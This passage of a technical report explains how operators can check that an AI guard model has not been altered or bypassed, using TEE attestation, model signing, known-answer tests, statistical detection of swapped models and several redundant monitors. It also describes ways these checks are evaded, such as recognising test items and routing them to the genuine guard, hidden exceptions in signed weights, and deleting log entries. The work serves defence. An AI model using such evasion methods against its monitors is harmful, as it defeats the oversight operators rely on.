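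A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose code the rest of the machine should be unable to read or change. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), even the operating system should be unable to do so. The hardware measures the program as it enters the TEE and keeps other software out afterwards. The measurement therefore remains good evidence that the program is unaltered, provided that the isolation holds and the program has no flaw that an attacker can exploit from outside.

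An intruder on the network could also pass the verifier's challenge to a genuine server, return its valid report, and then send the customers' messages to an altered server. To prevent this, the program in the TEE creates a pair of encryption keys and includes the public one in the signed report. Anyone who encrypts messages with that key knows that only the attested program can read them.

Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a commercial service in which the AI company runs its models inside trusted execution environments (TEEs) that cover both the main processor and the graphics processor, where most of a model's computation takes place. A program on the customer's side blocks the connection if the measurements differ from the approved ones or if a debugging mode is on. On some hardware, this program sends its own nonce and checks the evidence itself. On other hardware, it accepts a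 signed token from Intel's attestation service, which is valid for only a few minutes.

A matching hash shows the customer only that the software is the version Cohere approved. Cohere therefore publishes the source code, and says anyone can rebuild it and confirm the measurements match. This account comes from Cohere itself, which built the service mainly to keep customers' data secret. The same mechanism would reveal an altered guard if the operator ran the guard inside the measured environment.

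### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to a safety component. In its scenario, a user chats with an AI agent run by a developer they don't know. The developer claims that a well-known guardrail checks every answer, but the user cannot see whether it does. The developer is the adversary, and might skip the guardrail, misconfigure it or run an altered version.

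In their design, a public program *f* contains the guardrail and its settings. The developer's private agent is loaded into *f* afterwards. All of the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls pass through *f*, which applies the guardrail to them. The program runs in a TEE, and the proof consists of two hashes under one signature:

- *m*, the measurement, is a hash of *f* that the TEE takes when *f* loads. The guardrail is part of *f*, so changing a line of its code changes *m*.
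- *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), the commitment, is a hash of the user's input *x* together with the response *r*.

The user can compute the expected *m* from the public code, and *d* from the message they sent and the answer they received. If both match and the signature is valid, then *f* produced this answer to this message, and anyone can confirm from the code of *f* that the guardrail ran first. The developer never has to reveal the agent. The user needs *d* because *m* alone would show only that a genuine guardrail was running somewhere, not that it was used for this answer.

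Jin and colleagues built the system in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE service, using OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on GPT-5.1. They simulated three alterations. Changing a line of the guardrail's code produced the wrong *m* in all 10 attempts. Changing a random byte of the signed document invalidated the signature in all 100 attempts, and changing the response produced the wrong *d* in all 100. A hash comparison should catch every such change, so a miss would have meant a bug. The team ran these tests to confirm that their implementation was correct. They did not try to break the TEE or bypass *f*.

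The speed tests used two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a program that checks factual claims by searching the web.

| Step | Without TEE (ms) | With TEE (ms) | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 | 547 | 29.7% |
| Writing the response, Llama Guard test | 2,050 | 2,828 | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 | 20,408 | 27.8% |
| Writing the response, Loki test | 1,930 | 2,408 | 24.8% |

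The paper gives the average overhead as 34%, although the plain mean of these four figures is about 30%. Individual timings varied a lot. Producing the attestation took another 97.8 milliseconds, and checking it took 5.1 milliseconds. Few users would mind the delay in a chat where an answer already takes two or three seconds.

The machine with the trusted execution environment (TEE) cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for the ordinary one, a difference of about $130 a month. The TEE needs a bigger machine because it has to hold the guardrail's entire software environment in memory, including a small copy of Linux. The ratio is so high mainly because the ordinary machine is one of the smallest that Amazon rents. An operator that already uses large servers would see a smaller ratio.

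A more serious limitation is that Llama Guard ran outside the TEE. The program *f* called it through an outside company's service, so *m* covered the code that made the call but not the guard's weights. If an intruder at that company had swapped Llama Guard for a model that labels everything as safe, *m* would have stayed the same. Jin and colleagues leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust such services. To cover the weights, an operator would have to run the guard model in a TEE too, and the cost figures above would no longer apply.

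A valid proof is also little evidence of how well the guardrail works. In the team's tests, Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe texts, and every text it missed could have carried a valid proof. A malicious developer can also keep testing against the public guardrail until something harmful gets through. The authors therefore warn against advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. They also warn that the private agent, which the TEE does not measure, might bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the TEE, so they suggest restricting the agent to written instructions.

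### When the attacker is an outsider

Much of this applies to intruders as well as dishonest developers. An intruder who alters the guardrail changes *m*, just as the developer would. If the intruder instead diverts messages to an unguarded copy of the agent, they cannot produce a valid attestation for that copy's answers.

The second case can be detected only if a missing attestation counts as a failure. In the team's demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, users could ask for an attestation at any time. Few customers of an online shop would ask, so the company would do better to have software check automatically. For example, the payment system could require a valid attestation before each refund.

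Jin and colleagues had to make the guardrail public so that users could compute *m* themselves. An honest operator that only wants to detect intruders can compute *m* from its own build and keep the guardrail secret, so attackers have no copy to practise on. However, customers then have to rely on the operator's checks.

The operator's difficulty is keeping the verifier safe. In the original design, the user holds the expected value of *m*, where the dishonest developer cannot reach it. If an operator keeps that value on the same network as the guard, an intruder can overwrite it, just as they could a stored hash.

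The Telegram version also simplified the commitment by hashing the response without the input, so an intruder could attach an old "refund approved" and its valid attestation to a new request. To prevent this, the shops would need *d* to cover the request as well, and each request would have to include something unique, such as an order number.

### Swapped models, tools and instructions

Unlike Jin and colleagues, Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested what happens when nobody checks for alterations, though they altered parts of the main system rather than a safety component. They simulated organisations whose AI agents handle student records and exchange requests. Just before an agent's model runs, their software compares the model, a web-search tool and the agent's standing instructions with the versions recorded when the agent was set up.

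Each attack had 75 planned trials, covering five wordings and five models with three repetitions of each combination. A majority vote of five language models determined whether each attack had been stopped. With the check, the share of attacks stopped rose from 0% to 100% for a swapped model, from 81% to 100% for a replaced tool, and from 27% to 100% for altered instructions.

The results without the check are more informative, since a direct comparison will almost certainly detect a different model. Without the check, nothing stopped the swapped model because it simply did the agent's work. Some attacks that replaced tools or altered instructions failed because the models often refused to do something plainly harmful. If an intruder swapped a guard model for a more lenient one, probably nothing would stop it either, and it would keep returning verdicts as usual. The check's benefit against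 replaced tools is the least certain, because the authors treat swings of 10 to 25 points elsewhere in their results as noise.

These checks were plain comparisons that ran in the same process as the agent, with no signed report from hardware. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that an attacker who controls the machine could falsify them. Triton's makers exploited the same weakness to defeat the controller's firmware check. The software also checked only the names of the tool's code module and function, so an altered tool that kept those names would presumably have passed. The experiment is good evidence that operators need to check for tampering, but it does not test remote attestation.

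The same system keeps a log in which every entry is signed and contains a hash of the previous entry. In a short test, the software caught every kind of edit tried on an entry. It did not catch the deletion of entries from the end of the log, because nothing recorded how long the log should be, so an intruder could hide the last hour's work by deleting the latest entries. The paper suggests anchoring the log outside the organisation, which an operator could do by regularly sending the latest hash to somebody else.

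### Model signing in 2026

The industry has adopted signing more widely than any other part of this approach. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, runs the main project, OpenSSF Model Signing. Its software signs models of any size or format and, according to OpenSSF, works with several kinds of keys. NVIDIA has used it since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its own catalogue, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

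Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI working group, said in July 2026 on the OpenSSF podcast *What's in the SOSS?* that signing matters more for models than for ordinary software because nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it is malicious. He added that Kaggle, a model-sharing site, had integrated the signing software to sign models as users upload them and verify them on Kaggle's own servers. Version 1.1 of the software had been out since about October 2025, and version 1.2 was due soon.

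*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that producers sign models, but that operators still have to set up the signature check themselves on the servers that download and run them. One add-on checks signatures before a model server starts, and the software company Red Hat distributes a version of it. Maruseac hoped that PyTorch and JAX, the frameworks that many developers use to load models, would one day refuse a model with a bad signature. Until then, a company that signs its guard can still run a swapped one if it hasn't set up a check on the server.

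The signed model may also differ from the one that runs. Operators often quantise a model (store its weights with less precision to save memory), which changes its hash. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap". An operator could sign the quantised version separately, but would then need evidence that it came from the approved original. Maruseac said the current format holds only one claim per file, so a model with a long history needs dozens of extra files. Version 2 is meant to combine them. One early proposal put each claim on its own line, but he noted that somebody could delete a line.

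Guard models need frequent retraining, which makes verifying them more work. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that current methods have to measure the whole model again even after a small update. It also criticises existing checks for covering only the model and not the other software it runs with.

OpenSSF also plans to sign datasets and the instruction files that agents read, so the same scheme would cover something like the shops' rules file. Maruseac expected this to need little new code, since the software already treats a model as a folder of files. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) goes further, proposing an unbroken chain of signatures from the training data to each output. It is one author's draft, not an agreed standard.

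### Coverage of the five conditions

The evidence is strongest for the first condition, that the approved component is loaded. Wang and colleagues' kernel refused to load an altered module, and Jin and colleagues' measurement changed whenever the guardrail's code did. Neither team tested altering the component in memory after loading. A TEE should prevent such changes, but to protect the weights of a large guard model, the operator would need one that also covers the graphics processor, as Cohere's arrangement does.

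Attestation can establish the second, third and fifth conditions only if the operator measures the code that passes messages to the guardrail and releases the answers, as well as the guardrail itself. Proof-of-Guardrail includes this code in the measured program, so a valid attestation also shows that the message reached the guardrail and that the answer went out through it, but only for answers whose attestation somebody checks.

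Even then, the third condition is only partly covered. The commitment lets a customer confirm that the program received their exact message, but it doesn't cover what the agent looks up elsewhere. If an intruder edits the order database to show that a customer paid 5,000 euros, the approved guard will judge the refund on false data.

The fourth condition, that the verdicts are as specified, remains mostly unproven. Hashing the rules file covers the settings in it, but for a trained guard model, a hash shows only that the weights are the ones somebody approved. If the weights already contained a hidden exception when the company signed them, every later check would still pass.

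## The case for testing what the component does

Supporters of behavioural testing start from the problem that a company can validly sign a flawed guard. The shops in the running example want the service to refuse false refunds, and the most direct way to check is to request a false refund.

One such request passes through the whole service, so it tests all five conditions for protection together. An integrity check can find that every hash matches even when the service protects nobody. For example, if engineers leave a new guard in shadow mode after its trial and somebody approves those settings, the check will pass every day.

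Faults in the surrounding infrastructure also happen without any attacker. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A hash of the weights would not reveal faults such as routing errors that send requests to misconfigured servers.

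### Proof tests in industrial plants

The practice comes from industrial safety engineering. A shutdown valve may stand open for years, and if it has rusted in place, nobody finds out until it needs to close. *Proof testing* (Green, 2016) defines a proof test as a periodic test to detect dangerous hidden failures in a safety-related system. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, distinguishes dangerous failures from those that cause a needless shutdown, which everybody notices. The system's own diagnostics find some dangerous failures, but the rest stay hidden, and the chance that one is present grows until the next test.

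IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industries, requires owners to test the whole system, from sensor through controller to valve, according to PI Process Instrumentation's *Ensuring safety compliance with optimized proof testing*. By Schneider Electric's account, its laboratory test of the Petro Rabigh processors covered only one part of that chain.

Control Global's *SIS* gives a simple formula for the benefit of testing:

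average probability of failure on demand = ½ × λ × TI

Here λ is the rate of undetected dangerous failures and TI is the interval between tests. The formula includes a factor of one half because a failure that begins at a random moment goes undetected for half an interval on average. If a valve develops such a failure once in 50 years and its owner tests it every year, it will fail to close about one time in 100.

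That assumes a test that finds every fault. exida's *How does mission time proof test interval and proof test coverage impact PFDavg* adds a second term for the faults that the test cannot find, which accumulate over the system's working life. Suppose the yearly test finds 80% of the valve's faults and the valve stays in service for 20 years. The faults that the test can find contribute 0.008 to the average probability of failure, and the others contribute 0.04. The total of 0.048 is nearly five times as high as with a perfect test, and testing every month would barely help.

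Tampering makes the second term worse because an intruder, unlike rust, can choose an alteration that the tests miss. Nobody knows how often intruders alter guards, so an operator cannot put a reliable λ into the formula. The operator can still calculate how quickly its tests would expose an alteration.

### Known-answer tests on the live path

A known-answer test uses an input for which the operator has decided the correct verdict in advance. For the shops, one such input might be a request for a 5,000-euro refund on an order that cost 50 euros. A test program sends the request from an ordinary customer account to the same address that customers use, then checks the payment system to see whether money went out. The company should own the receiving account so that a failed test costs it nothing.

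If the program sent the item straight to the guard, it would test the guard's decisions but miss every fault in the connection. Some items should also be harmless requests that the service ought to grant, because otherwise a guard that has crashed and blocks everything would pass every test.

When a harmful item gets through, the operator knows that something is wrong but not whether the fault is in the guard, the rules file or the connection. Hashes then help narrow the search.

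The test items must look like ordinary traffic. Otherwise, an intruder who controls the connection could recognise them, send them to the genuine guard, and let everything else bypass it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe an equivalent trick, which they call "benchmark evasion", in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* A dishonest company that rents out access to models spots well-known test questions, for example by comparing incoming text with a list, and answers them with the model it advertises while giving other customers a cheaper one.

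The shops' test program therefore needs fresh wordings, many accounts with plausible order histories, and irregular timing. It should run on a machine that the intruder is unlikely to control, because anyone who can read the list of test items can prepare for them. An intruder who can read the log can also look for test accounts by searching for ones that ask for outrageous refunds every week and never buy anything.

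### How many items a test needs

Suppose an altered guard passes a share *p* of the test items that it used to block. Each item misses the alteration with probability 1 − *p*. If the operator draws the items at random, *n* of them all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so

probability of exposing the alteration = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For 95% confidence, *n* has to be large enough to bring (1 − *p*)^*n* down to 0.05.

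| Share of formerly blocked items that now pass | Items needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, the operator needs about 3/*p* items. The same formula applies to routing faults. At their peak, Anthropic's bugs affected 16% of requests. If the same share were bypassing the guard, 18 test items would be enough, provided that the router chose a server separately for each one. Anthropic's bugs may have lasted for weeks partly because slightly worse answers are much harder to recognise than a refund that should not have gone out.

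The calculation is limited because *p* is a share of the test items, not of the harmful requests that real customers might send. If the altered guard approves false refunds only for camera lenses, and none of the items mentions a camera lens, then *p* is zero and adding more items like these won't reveal the change. An operator can widen the range of items but cannot cover every exception an intruder might invent, especially one that responds only to a secret trigger.

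### How long an alteration lasts

Now suppose that tests run every *T* hours and each one catches the alteration with probability *d*. The intruder makes the change at a random moment, so the next test is on average *T*/2 hours away. The expected number of tests until one succeeds is 1/*d*, which means 1/*d* − 1 further intervals after that first test. Adding the two gives

mean time undetected = *T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2)

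With hourly tests that each have a 25% chance of detecting an alteration, the mean delay before detection is 3.5 hours. If every test succeeds, the mean delay is half the interval between tests, as in the industrial formula. Some delays would be much longer than the mean. With *d* = 0.25, about 6% of alterations would go undetected through ten tests in a row.

Together, the two formulas give the average time to detect an alteration. With a batch of 29 items every hour, an alteration with *p* = 10% is detected after about 33 minutes on average. At *p* = 1%, each batch has about a one in four chance of detecting it, so the average rises to about three and a half hours, and at *p* = 0.1% it is roughly 34 hours. Sending one item every two minutes instead barely changes the detection time for subtle alterations, but it reveals a completely disabled guard in about a minute on average. Evenly spaced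 test items also look more like customer traffic than hourly batches do.

All this depends on using new messages in every test. If the company sends the same 29 messages each hour and the altered guard still blocks them, every later test will also miss the alteration, which can last indefinitely, like the accumulating faults exida describes.

### Items that the intact guard reliably blocks

The formulas also assume that a healthy guard blocks every test item, so that even one getting through clearly indicates trouble. But real guards often miss text that a person would call harmful. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe texts, and about four in ten of the texts it flagged were safe. The texts came from ToxicChat, a collection of chat messages, and results on other material could differ.

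If the operator picked unsafe texts at random, an unaltered Llama Guard 3 would let through about 46% of them. The operator could then only look for a change in that rate, which takes far more data. Suppose an alteration makes the guard let through 1% of the texts it used to block, which lowers the share it blocks from 54% to about 53.5%. To detect that drop with 95% confidence, while raising a false alarm in no more than 5% of tests, the operator would need about 92,000 texts, instead of the 299 needed when the unaltered guard blocks every test text.

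The remedy is to screen the items first. The company sends each candidate to the approved guard several times, in a setting it trusts, and keeps only those that the guard blocks every time. The items that remain must be blocked very reliably, because even if a healthy guard blocks each one 999 times in 1,000, a test of 29 items an hour will produce about five false alarms a week. Sending a failed item again, with a few similar ones, would identify most of these as false alarms.

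Screening for test items that a guard reliably blocks makes the test less sensitive to small changes in the guard's threshold. The most reliably blocked items score far above the threshold, so the guard will still block them if an intruder raises it slightly. Items close to the threshold are the first to get through, but a healthy guard sometimes passes them too. A sensible test set would contain both kinds. A single pass among the reliable items would raise an alarm, while the operator would only count passes among the borderline ones.

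### Detecting a changed model from its answers

A handful of known-answer items may not reveal that an intruder has swapped a model. Separate research examines how to tell from a model's ordinary output whether it has been replaced. Most of this research concerns companies that advertise one model and serve a cheaper one, but the statistical problem is much the same when an intruder makes the swap.

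Directly comparing the text that models produce is a poor way to detect changes. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish four models from quantised copies of themselves, using 10,000 outputs from each version, but accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. Treating any mismatch as tampering would instead cause constant false alarms. Even with random word choice switched off, the answers of two models from commercial services never exactly matched those from the team's own copies across 100 questions, probably because of small differences in hardware and software.

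Cai and colleagues also tested model equality testing, which compares the overall pattern of answers from two sources. It worked better on larger models, but when only 20% of the answers came from a quantised copy, it raised an alarm no more often than its 5% false-alarm rate. They concluded that no software method was reliable against a determined cheat and that trusted hardware offered the strongest protection.

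Later methods have improved on this, mostly by getting more information from each query. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and record the probabilities the model assigns to its possible first words. These vary a little between identical requests, so the method compares averages over many requests. It could detect changes as small as one step of further training, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The team monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None has been confirmed, because the providers the team asked either did not reply or would not give details. Only 23% of the services the team could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned the probabilities the method needs.

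A 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues describes a test that doesn't need those probabilities. When the randomness in word choice is set to its minimum, a model nearly always gives the same first word to the same prompt. But for a few prompts, two words are almost exactly tied, and the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that only one word appears. The team sent five such prompts to 53 services once a day, collecting three answers to each. In 23 days they flagged eight lasting changes, one of which was confirmed by the provider's public changelog. Borderline items are useful for testing a guard for the same reason, since a tiny change to the guard can change its verdict on them.

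The newest method, from October 2026, looks for a small share of substituted answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run their own copy of the advertised model and calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it:

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σσ²

For each token (a word or part of a word), *s* is its surprise under the genuine model, *H* is the average surprise expected under that model at that point, and σ² is the variance. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the answers together, so the method first adjusts for a common shift. It then counts the answers whose *z* is still above 3 and compares that count with the counts from 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

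In 13 of 16 test settings, API-TAIL had at least a 69% chance of detecting a provider that used a substitute model for 10% of its answers. This took 200 requests and cost less than $0.16. Across 26 services that appeared honest, API-TAIL's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. Two older tests detected none of the 10% substitutions in the settings where the team compared all three under the same calibration. But API-TAIL had at most a 7% chance of detecting the previous release of the same model when it was served from its developer's own platform and wrote long answers, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. The same substitute from another provider was much easier to detect. Mei and colleagues also cite work showing that a dishonest service can imitate another model's fingerprint.

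For a guard, it matters more whether the model still behaves safely than whether it is the same model. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for changes in one chosen behaviour, such as how toxic the answers are, and lets the operator set how much change to tolerate. The test works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1, in which a small neural network bets on differences between the old version's scores and the new version's. If the behaviour hasn't changed, the stake has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the test runs. This suits continuous monitoring, where repeating ordinary tests produces more and more false alarms.

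The team further trained three models to remove their safety training, and kept ten altered versions of each. The test detected even the versions closest to the original Llama 3 model in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 samples, and it needed fewer samples for versions further away. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%. An operator could score a guard's verdicts the same way if it keeps a trusted copy of the old guard to run alongside the new one.

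The other methods don't transfer so directly. A guard often returns a single word or a score, which gives API-TAIL little text to work with. But an operator can read its own guard's scores, while outside auditors usually see only answers. Recording those scores for a fixed set of inputs should reveal many changes before any verdict flips. However, this would check only the guard, and an intruder could learn to recognise the fixed inputs. The operator would therefore still need known-answer tests through the live service.

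### Watching the share of blocked requests

The operator can also look for signs of tampering in ordinary traffic, without sending tests. The most obvious sign is a sudden drop in the share of requests that the guard blocks. For example, a service that handles a million requests a day and blocks 0.05% of them will block about 500. If the blocks are independent, the daily count will usually be between 455 and 545, so a drop to 250 would stand out the same day.

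A fall of 5%, to 475 blocks a day, would look like chance on any one day. A CUSUM chart, a tool from factory quality control that Chauvin and colleagues suggest for their probability data, adds up the daily shortfalls. After 16 days the total would be about 400 blocks, more than four times the variation expected by chance. The operator should measure the shortfall against a fixed baseline, because one that follows recent traffic would fall along with the block rate if an intruder weakened the guard gradually.

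Response times can also suggest that a guard is being skipped. If the main model normally waits for a guard about as fast as Llama Guard 3 before it starts writing, skipping the guard would make answers arrive about 0.4 seconds sooner. Individual times vary by more than that, but the change would be clear in the average of 1,000 messages.

Neither signal is specific to tampering. The block rate also falls when a group of fraudsters gives up or a holiday brings in many new customers, and answers get faster when engineers buy better machines. A careful intruder can hide both changes by blocking some harmless messages and adding a short delay. Because these signals take almost no effort to collect, an operator can watch them constantly. When one changes, the operator can look for the cause by sending several hundred known-answer items at once instead of the usual few at a time.

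## The case for several independent monitors

A guard altered to approve false refunds only for camera lenses can pass every known-answer test. A second guard on the same live traffic checks the first such request as soon as the fraudster sends it. If only the second guard flags it, the operator has a reason to investigate.

Supporters of several monitors also argue that they make an attacker do more work. Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of taking control of any one monitor. If three monitors run on different systems and different people hold the credentials, the chance of controlling all three is one in a thousand, provided that success against one doesn't help against the others. The attacker also has to alter all three at almost the same moment, because the altered monitors will otherwise give different results from the unaltered ones.

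Comparing monitors also doesn't require an approved hash or a verdict decided beforehand. Different verdicts from two monitors on the same request can reveal a problem, even if nobody anticipated the request.

### Comparing two components

The simplest arrangement is duplication with comparison, in which two components do the same job and the system reacts when their results differ. Knight and Leveson describe two examples in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). On the Airbus A310, two programs on separate microprocessors controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, and the crew could still land using backup procedures. On the railways around Gothenburg, Sweden, a difference between two programs turned the signals red.

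Both systems needed a safe state to fall back on, because a disagreement between two components doesn't show which is wrong. The comparison between processors that exposed Triton also ended in a safe stop. For the shops, the equivalent would be to hold a refund until a person has looked at it.

### Majority voting

With three monitors, the operator can follow the majority, keep the service running and examine the one that disagrees. If *f* of the *n* monitors are altered, the unaltered ones are still a majority as long as *n* > 2*f*, so three monitors can tolerate one altered monitor and five can tolerate two.

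This assumes that a trustworthy program sends every monitor the same request and counts each verdict once. Without such a program, the monitors have to exchange verdicts and agree among themselves. An altered monitor can then send different verdicts to different monitors, which computer scientists call equivocation.

Suppose monitors A, B and C have to agree on a verdict. B receives "block" from A, but C reports to B that A sent "allow". B cannot tell whether A sent two different verdicts or C is misreporting what A sent. A fourth monitor, D, would give B another report of A's verdict, and B could then use the majority of the three versions it has received.

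*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proved that, with unsigned messages, agreement is possible only if more than two-thirds of the participants are honest (*n* > 3*f*, where *f* of the *n* participants are dishonest). A system therefore needs four monitors to tolerate one that has been altered, and seven to tolerate two. Digital signatures relax this limit, because a monitor that signs two contradictory verdicts on the same request leaves proof that it did so.

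An AI service can usually avoid the problem with less overhead. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) describes a design in which a gateway receives one copy of each proposed action, forwards it to all the monitors and collects their signed verdicts. This brings the requirement for factual checks back to *n* > 2*f*, but an intruder who controls the gateway no longer needs to alter any monitor.

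### Identical copies and different monitors

Identical copies of a monitor agree on almost every request, so even one clear disagreement suggests that somebody has altered a copy or that a machine has failed. But copies also share every flaw, so if the approved weights contain a hidden exception, all the copies will approve the same fraudulent requests and comparing them won't reveal the problem.

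Monitors can differ in several ways, and each protects against a different problem:

- **Model.** A guard with another design and other training data is less likely to have the same blind spots.
- **Maker.** An intruder who gets into the company that trained one guard doesn't automatically reach the other.
- **Data source.** If every guard reads the shops' order database, an intruder who edits the database deceives them all. A guard that reads the payment processor's records would still see the true amount.
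- **Administrator.** If different people hold the credentials, one stolen password is not enough to alter every monitor.

Two monitors that use different models will disagree about many harmless requests even when both work properly, which makes their disagreement a weaker sign of tampering.

### Two guards on 100,000 requests

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 500 are harmful. Guards A and B each catch 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. If their errors are independent, an average day looks like this:

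| Flagged by | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both guards | 405 | 10 | 415 |
| A alone | 45 | 985 | 1,030 |
| B alone | 45 | 985 | 1,030 |
| Neither | 5 | 97,520 | 97,525 |

If an intruder silences guard A, the number of requests that A alone flags falls from 1,030 a day to zero, and the number that B alone flags rises to 1,445. With evenly spread traffic, A alone normally flags a request about every 84 seconds, so a program that tracks the count could raise an alarm within 15 minutes.

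A more careful intruder alters A to pass only ten harmful requests of their own. B catches about nine of them, which raises the count for B alone from 1,030 to 1,039. That count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 32, so nobody would notice nine more. Even if the intruder did this every day and nothing else about the traffic changed, the cumulative excess would take about 200 days to reach four standard deviations of the cumulative count.

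The fraud may still fail, depending on how the operator combines the verdicts. If either guard can block a request by itself, B stops nine of the intruder's ten requests even though nobody has noticed the change to A. On a normal day, this rule stops 495 of the 500 harmful requests, but it also blocks about 1,980 harmless ones, compared with 995 for a single guard. If the operator blocks only requests that both guards flag, just ten harmless requests are blocked on a normal day, but 95 harmful ones get through, as do all ten of the intruder's.

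To notice the alteration as well, the operator could run a second copy of guard A under another administrator. Small differences between machines would normally make the two copies disagree on only a few borderline requests, so nine clear disagreements in a day would stand out. The second copy is meant to reveal tampering with A, while B catches some of what A's design misses.

### Separately written programs that fail together

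The table depends on the assumption that a harmful request that gets past A is no more likely than any other to get past B. Knight and Leveson tested the same assumption for ordinary software. Engineers had proposed that separate teams each write a version of a critical program and that the versions vote, because they expected the versions to rarely fail on the same input.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested several million times.

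Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Based on the statistics in the paper, we would expect about 126 such tests if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer works with limited precision. Shared teaching doesn't explain the overlap well, because every common fault found in the early analysis involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of the problem might be harder for everyone.

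Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs, and that it did not show voting to be useless. Advocates of the technique still criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Forty-eight programs passed the entry test. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million tests, when about 115 such tests were expected. Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of all possible groups of three had no failures.

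Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A guard's specification is its written policy on what to allow. If that policy is unclear about whether a partial refund counts towards the limit, two guards from different makers could both get it wrong.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of multiple-choice results from 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer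 on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

For guards that only allow or block requests, the more relevant measure is how often two of them miss the same harmful request. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for language models that judge the proposed actions of AI agents. Of 560 actions that should have been stopped, two judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. Judges from different vendors were hardly more independent than judges from the same vendor.

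A formula in Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, shows what this does to the two-guard example. If the guards miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the harmful requests and their misses have correlation ρ, then

probability that both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The figures for Yang's two judges correspond to a ρ of about 0.43. With that ρ and *p*₁ = *p*₂ = 0.1, 4.9% of the harmful requests would get past both guards, or about 24 a day instead of the 5 expected if their misses were independent. The second guard would still be worth having, since guard A alone would miss 50.

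More judges of the same kind add little. The usual estimate of how many independent votes a panel of *n* judges is worth is

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is now the average correlation between the judges' errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel to check product data, measured a ρ of 0.36 among 21 combinations of models and instructions. They were worth about 2.6 votes, and however many more the team added, the total could not exceed 1/0.36, or 2.8. Other panels did similarly badly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives 2.2 votes for its nine judges, which were all wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5.

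Mixing model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. But a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. When *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models, the majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model.

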